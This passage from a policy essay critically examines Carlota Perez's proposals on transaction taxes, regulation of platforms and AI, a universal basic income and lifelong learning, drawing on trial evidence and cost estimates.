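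By 2018 Perez also wanted the tax to help pay for the development of poorer countries. This conflicts with its first purpose, because a rate high enough to stop super-fast trading would collect very little from it. Tax Research UK's *Monetary policy is dead* (2021) points out that supporters of such taxes have often proposed low rates because they wanted revenue rather than a change in behaviour. Perez would have to decide which purpose matters more to her before she could set a rate.

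She concedes that governments cannot easily do this alone. In 2011 she said that regulating finance only at the national level "makes no sense at all". In 2018 she added that the financial industry had intensely resisted talks about a transactions tax, and that its campaign donations give it power over politicians.

National taxes on trading have had mixed results, depending largely on their design. Sweden taxed trades that went through Swedish brokers in the 1980s, and investors moved much of their business to London. Britain charges 0.5% on purchases of shares in British companies and collects billions of pounds a year. Buyers cannot avoid the tax by moving abroad, because they must pay it to register as owners. But Britain exempts the dealers who constantly quote prices, and other traders can avoid the tax by using derivatives, contracts that follow a share's price without a change of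 owner. A single country can therefore tax purchases of its companies' shares, but it would struggle to stop the rapid trading that Perez objects to.

### The evidence from post-war taxes

Perez uses the American record to argue that high taxes need not discourage investment. In 2018 she wrote that the top rate of income tax was as high as 93% after the Second World War, yet investment averaged a fairly stable 16% of GDP until 1970. After the tax cuts that followed, she wrote, it averaged 17% but varied between 13% and 20%.

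Perez's figure for the top tax rate is close to the post-war peak of 92%, reached in 1952 and 1953. Her dividing line between periods is less accurate, because Congress had already lowered the top rate to 70% by 1965. The last years of her high-tax period therefore belong partly in the lower-tax period she compares it with.

Hardly anyone paid these rates on most of their income. In the 1950s, the 91% rate applied only to the part of a single person's income above $200,000, more than $2 million in today's money. Piketty, Saez and Gabriel Zucman later estimated that the richest 1% paid about 42% of their income in all taxes during that decade, compared with about 36% in 2014. Their overall tax burden therefore fell much less than the top rate did. Companies also funded much of the investment from their own profits. A high personal tax rate may even have encouraged this, because owners paid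 less tax if they left the money in the business. From 1954, Congress let companies write off new equipment faster, and from 1962 it gave them a tax credit for investment.

The evidence on investment may support Perez more strongly than she claims. Gross investment includes replacing worn-out equipment, and computers wear out much sooner than factories. Her figures appear to be for gross investment, so a rise from 16% to 17% could hide a fall in what companies added beyond replacements.

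She also overlooks a useful precedent for her capital gains schedule. In the 1950s, Americans who sold an asset within six months paid ordinary income tax on the gain, at rates of up to 91%. After six months they paid at most 25%. Golden age tax rules therefore gave investors a strong incentive to hold assets for more than six months, though that is hardly long-term investment and few people faced the top rate.

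All this refutes the claim that high top tax rates necessarily stop investment. It doesn't show how much such rates reduce investment, because pent-up demand and military orders might have kept it high under almost any tax system.

### What Perez says about platforms and AI companies

Perez is much less specific about technology companies than about finance. Her 2024 article recommends regulating "industries and platforms to address known social harms" but doesn't list the harms. In the 2025 interview, she included "regulating the monopolistic giants" among the changes that governments made before earlier golden ages. The August 2025 column in The Irish Times gives her example of antitrust agencies, which politicians set up to restrain overly powerful companies.

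In her articles and printed interviews, Carlota Perez makes no specific proposal for breaking up technology companies, sharing their data, licensing or testing AI systems, or making developers liable for harm. She came closest in 2018, when she briefly mentioned the British writer James Plunkett, who was looking at how to protect consumers from websites that charge each customer a different price. Her own list of articles contains nothing on AI after March 2024.

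Perez's theory may partly explain the silence on break-ups. In a 2009 interview with Rutherford, *Financial bubbles and economic crises*, she described the later period of each revolution as "more oligopolistic", meaning that a few large companies dominate each industry. The post-war carmakers dominated their industry and still paid good wages. She could therefore want governments to control how large companies behave without making them smaller. The history of antitrust does not settle the matter, since American authorities split up Standard Oil in 1911 but left many other large companies intact.

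The focus on known harms is a bigger limitation. It suits social media, whose effects people have had two decades to observe. But AI developers release systems with new abilities every few months, and a government that waits until the harms are known will often act too late. Testing and licensing are meant for cases where the harms are not yet known. Perez wrote in 2024 that the information revolution is mature enough for us to know how to manage it, which follows from treating AI as one of its later stages. Even if AI is a later stage, it can bring unfamiliar dangers.

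### Two more specific approaches

The European Union's Digital Markets Act illustrates the choices that Perez leaves open. Since March 2024, it has imposed fixed duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above those of rivals or combine personal data from different services without consent. The European Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations, and can order a company that systematically breaks the rules to sell parts of its business. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million, about two days of the company's profit, and Meta €200 million.

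The Act covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for generative AI, so the Commission has used the existing ones to address AI. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to treat Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI assistants access to Android features, and on whether chatbot makers can obtain its search data. These duties concern competition and would do little about addictive design or unsafe models, for which the EU has separate laws.

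Mazzucato wants governments to go further and shape AI markets before companies settle on how to make money from them. *Resisting digital feudalism*, which PubAffairs Bruxelles published at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, sets out her case. She argues that Google and Facebook filled their services with advertising and addictive content once they controlled users' attention. AI companies could do something similar, for example by charging for privacy or for a small business's place in search results. Even a free AI model would depend on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

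Perez would require platforms to disclose how their algorithms direct attention. She criticises AI developers for concealing their training data, the safeguards on their models and the harm their products do. For infrastructure, she points to EuroStack, a proposal for European chips, cloud computing, AI and data that governments would run as public goods.

Perez shares Mazzucato's premise that governments should create and shape markets instead of merely repairing them, which the two argued together in 2014. Mazzucato applies it to AI in more detail than Perez does and at an earlier point, while business models can still change. Disclosure is the more practical of Mazzucato's ideas, but it would not reduce the cloud companies' power. EuroStack might, but it would have to compete with American companies that have huge data-centre budgets, and Mazzucato does not say how Europe would pay for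 it.

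## Proposals on welfare and education

Perez hopes her tax proposals will create more good jobs, but her welfare proposals assume that many people will not have a steady one. In September 2021 she said that the post-war welfare state kept up demand by guaranteeing workers a continuous income. This was fairly simple because most breadwinners had one employer for years and needed help only when a job ended. In December 2018 Perez argued that digital work no longer fits that pattern. Freelancers, gig workers and people on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, may earn a lot one month and little the next, while their rent stays the same.

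Irregular work has spread less than Perez implied, at least in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 7.4% of workers as independent contractors in 2023, the same share as in 2005. That survey counts only main jobs, though, and tax records show more people earning side income through apps. The evidence better supports her claim that the old insurance has gaps. In a normal year fewer than three in ten unemployed Americans receive unemployment benefit, and the self-employed usually cannot claim it, so Congress had to create an emergency scheme for them in 2020. That year Perez wrote that the number of people who would have no income if they fell ill showed the need for a universal basic income.

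### The basic income design

A universal basic income is a regular payment to every citizen without a means test or a work requirement. Perez set out her most detailed proposal for one in December 2018. Every citizen of an advanced country would receive it from birth to death, and it would cover food, transport and minimal shelter. It would replace unemployment benefit but not disability allowances or any other benefits. People could earn a further one and a half or two times the basic income before paying tax. Above that, the first layers of tax would gradually recover the payment, and anyone earning at least four times the basic income would return all of it.

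Perez expects the payment to support people while they train, volunteer or look after a baby, and to let them hold out for a job that suits their skills. It would also support artists and innovators when they are starting out. On her website, she adds that anyone who thinks it harmful to give people something for nothing should, to be consistent, also oppose inheritance. This is a fair reply to the moral objection, but it doesn't address practical objections about work and cost.

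Perez did not calculate how steeply the tax would recover the payment. The calculation below uses an illustrative basic income of $10,000. The result depends on whether, by earning "four basic incomes", she meant $40,000 in earnings or $40,000 including the basic income, which a worker would reach by earning $30,000.

| What counts towards the four | Untaxed earnings | Earnings at which the whole payment is returned | Recovered from each extra dollar in between |
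|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings alone | $15,000 | $40,000 | 40% |
| Earnings alone | $20,000 | $40,000 | 50% |
| Earnings plus basic income | $15,000 | $30,000 | 67% |
| Earnings plus basic income | $20,000 | $30,000 | 100% |

In the last case, people earning $20,000 and $30,000 would both end up with $30,000, so nobody would have a financial reason to work the extra hours. Perez can hardly have intended this and probably meant earnings alone. Even then the rate is high. The more generous threshold also leads to the higher rate, because it leaves a narrower band of earnings from which to recover the same $10,000.

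By comparison, Britain's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, takes away 55 pence for each extra pound of take-home pay. Perez's design does much better than unemployment benefit, which usually stops altogether when someone starts a full-time job. A full-time job at the American federal minimum wage pays about $15,000 a year, and the worker would keep all of it along with the basic income. The incentive would be weaker for people trying to move from that wage to an ordinary one. Charging low earners at least 40% on part of their wages also fits badly with her plan to shift taxes from wages to energy.

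Perez's rule would let some people keep the payment without needing it, contrary to her claim that only people who really need it would keep it. A millionaire's baby would keep the full amount because the baby earns nothing, and so would a millionaire's spouse who did not work. Assessing families together would fix this, but it would tax the second earner in some couples from the first dollar.

### The dispute over a negative income tax

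Brynjolfsson and McAfee, whose book Perez was criticising, preferred a negative income tax, in which the government tops up low earnings and reduces the top-up as earnings rise. According to Perez, they argued that a basic income would remove the incentive to work and that being out of work harms people psychologically. She agreed about the harm but thought a secure income might make people want to work. If idleness was their main worry, she added, they could have proposed guaranteed public jobs, as the economist Stephanie Kelton does.

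Perez had several objections to a negative income tax. Employers might cut wages because the state would make up the difference, and officials would struggle to calculate payments for people whose income changes every month. She also found it unclear whether someone with no job would get the full amount.

Under the negative income tax that Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, a person with no earnings receives the maximum payment. Perez seems to have been thinking of tax credits that go only to people in work. The two policies also affect wages differently. In a 2010 simulation by the economist Jesse Rothstein, tax credits drew more people into work, which pushed pay down, and each dollar of spending raised after-tax incomes by only 73 cents. With a negative income tax, some people worked less, employers had to offer more, and each dollar raised incomes by $1.39. These results support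 Perez's objection as applied to tax credits, but not her rejection of the negative income tax.

The basic income Perez proposes is very close to a negative income tax. At a recovery rate of 40%, someone who earns $30,000 receives $10,000, pays back $6,000 and ends up with $34,000. A negative income tax with the same thresholds would pay that person $4,000. Since extra work brings the same reward under both schemes, they should discourage it about equally.

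Perez's case for a basic income over income-tested support is stronger on when the money arrives. In the first year of Britain's tax credits, the government overpaid about a third of the awards and then asked for the money back. A basic income can be paid without predicting anyone's earnings, but the tax office still has to recover it from the same irregular earners. For example, a freelancer might earn $5,000 a month for three months and nothing for the rest of the year. She would return nothing if the tax office assessed her yearly income of $15,000, but would return three months of basic income, or $2,500, if it assessed each month separately. Perez did not say which method she would use. Yearly assessment is fairer, but a freelancer who has had a good year could face a year-end bill of up to $10,000.

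### Accounts that smooth irregular pay

In the same text, Perez suggested that banks could deal with part of the problem by letting people deposit whatever they earned and withdraw a fixed amount each month. They would pay interest when the account was overdrawn and earn interest when it was in credit.

Many households could use such an account. Jonathan Morduch and Rachel Schneider followed 235 low- and middle-income American households for a year and found that income was at least 25% above or below its average in five months out of twelve. But the account would only even out income, so a driver who averaged $1,200 a month would still have to live on $1,200. The bank would also take on the risk that a customer's income stays low after a bad month. It would probably charge insecure workers more or turn them away, so the idea would be more useful to consultants than to delivery drivers.

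### What happens to work in cash trials

Perez wrote in 2018 that experiments with basic income had not proven that people would choose not to work, but she did not name the experiments. Later results mostly support her, although some show an effect on work.

Finland's trial is the closest in purpose to her design, because the payment replaced unemployment benefit. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who kept the money if they found a job. They worked about as much as other unemployed people in the first year and about six days more in the second. However, the government had changed the benefit rules in the meantime, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the payment.

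A larger payment in the United States had a less favourable result. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 on a trial that gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group, and their labour market participation was two percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower, or 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. They also did not find better jobs, which is evidence against Perez's argument that a financial cushion improves the match between people and work.

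A German trial of basic income found no reduction in work. From 2021, the association Mein Grundeinkommen paid €1,200 a month for three years to 122 people who lived alone, and the German Institute for Economic Research compared them with 1,580 others. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week. The recipients changed jobs and took up further training more often, as Perez would expect. The sample is small, and people living alone may not respond as parents or couples would.

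None of these trials tested the part of Perez's design that is most likely to discourage work. Recipients kept the whole payment however much they earned, whereas she would recover at least 40 cents of each extra dollar over a wide range of earnings. The best evidence on this comes from four negative income tax experiments that the US government ran between 1968 and 1982, which reduced payments by 30% to 80% of any extra earnings. Philip Robins compared them in 1985 and found that husbands worked about two weeks less per year and wives about three weeks less, or between 1.5 and 2.3 hours less per week. That is a larger reduction than in the recent American trial, but far less than giving up work.

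All of these people could still look for jobs in a functioning labour market. If AI permanently removed a large share of jobs, willingness to work would matter less, and the main problem would be funding a basic income when far fewer people earned enough to pay it back.

### What it would cost

Perez's main reply to critics who call a basic income unaffordable is that they should subtract from its cost the money that comes back through tax. She also expects it to save money on the officials who check that claimants are looking for work, and on police, prisons and health care. She adds that no costing assumes tax rates close to the top American rates of the 1950s.

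Perez is right that the net cost is what counts, but it is still very large. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans comes to $3.4 trillion. Roughly half of them are children, pensioners or other people outside the labour force. If none of them returned the payment, the cost would be $1.7 trillion a year before counting anyone on low wages. By comparison, Social Security, the public pension system, cost about $1.5 trillion in 2024. The only benefit Perez would replace is unemployment insurance, which costs less than $40 billion in a normal year. Paying children less and counting pensions as earnings would reduce the bill considerably, but her design includes neither. The payment is also well below the official American poverty guideline for a person living alone, which was $15,650 in 2025.

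Perez also suggested that governments could "print" the first round of a basic income, as they had found money for the banks after 2008. The comparison is weak because American banks repaid their rescue money and the Federal Reserve received bonds for the money it created. Households would spend a basic income and need another one the next year. Pandemic support payments are a better comparison, and Perez called some of them "a sort of 'basic income'" in her 2025 interview with Lebdioui. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that American pandemic support may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021.

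In 2018, Perez mentioned a cheaper first step proposed by the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity. People under 55 would receive £5,000 a year for up to two years, at a time of their choosing within a decade, so that they could pursue a project of their own. One way to fund this was to borrow at the very low interest rates of the time and invest the money, but governments now pay much more to borrow.

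Perez has not restated her thresholds since. In 2020 she called more loosely for "some sort of" practical and unbureaucratic basic income, and her March 2024 article on AI does not mention the idea. Responding to the social designer Hilary Cottam's plan for a new welfare system, Perez also argued that even a well-designed safety net is not enough, and that society has to be fairer to begin with so that welfare serves a shrinking minority.

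### Learning throughout life

People who frequently change jobs also need to keep learning, and a basic income would support them while they did. In November 2018 Perez described the present education system as a "mass production model" that moves everyone along the same line from kindergarten to doctorate. When people leave that line largely determines their place in working life. She wants universities to let working adults return for a single class and learn beside younger students, who would benefit from their experience. A wide network of institutions would offer certificates in subjects from pottery to engineering, in person or online.

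Perez's historical precedent is the age of steel, when Germany and the United States built up specialised university education and trained highly skilled workers. She considers this fundamental to their overtaking Britain. This is a good argument for spending on education, but those countries expanded formal schooling, so their example is little evidence of whether a looser system of short courses would work. Employers would also need to know what each certificate is worth, which gets harder as there are more of them, and Perez did not say who would vouch for them.

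She also proposed exempting all spending on education from tax, as governments did with mortgage payments to encourage home ownership. This would give the least help to the people who most need retraining. On a $5,000 course, a deduction saves an American in the top federal tax bracket $1,850, someone in the 12% bracket $600, and someone too poor to owe income tax nothing. George Bulman and Caroline Hoxby found in 2015 that American tax credits for higher education had almost no effect on whether people enrolled. A grant paid before the course begins would suit her purpose better.

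Perez has recently said more about university research than about teaching. In 2025 she told Lebdioui that most of academia had become an internal discussion club with very little contact with reality. She wants researchers to work across disciplines and interview people in business and government, and she wants universities to value good teaching and social impact more highly. These are sensible aims, but they leave open how a university would run or pay for the open classrooms she proposed in 2018.

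### How well online courses work

In December 2018 Perez agreed with Brynjolfsson and McAfee that massive open online courses, which anyone can join, could widen access to education and reduce its cost. But Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente examined six years of courses from Harvard and MIT and found that about 3% of participants completed their course in 2017–18. That figure exaggerates the failure, because many participants had only wanted to look around. Among people who paid for a certificate, 46% finished.

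Online teaching can also be worse for students who are already enrolled in a degree. DeVry University, a large for-profit American college, taught the same courses online and in classrooms. Eric Bettinger and colleagues found in 2017 that taking a course online lowered students' grades by 0.44 points on a four-point scale and made them less likely to stay at the university.

The best evidence for Perez comes from adults with jobs. In 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology started an online master's degree in computer science that cost about $7,000. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission. Few of those just below it enrolled elsewhere, so the degree reached people who would otherwise not have studied. The typical applicant was 34 and employed. But the applicants already had a first degree, so their success does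 not show that online courses can retrain a warehouse worker who left school at sixteen.

Perez's detailed education proposals all predate generative AI. Her *Interviews and Podcasts* lists a 2021 podcast on the role of education in the information revolution, but no later interview devoted to the subject. In October 2025 she included education and skills among the state's tasks but did not discuss how AI might change either.

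AI could provide the individual help that online courses lack, but a badly designed tutor can do harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but then sat an exam without it and scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm. Chatbots also make the certificates that Perez wants harder to trust, because employers cannot tell who did the coursework. Supervised exams would help, but they would make short courses more expensive and less flexible.
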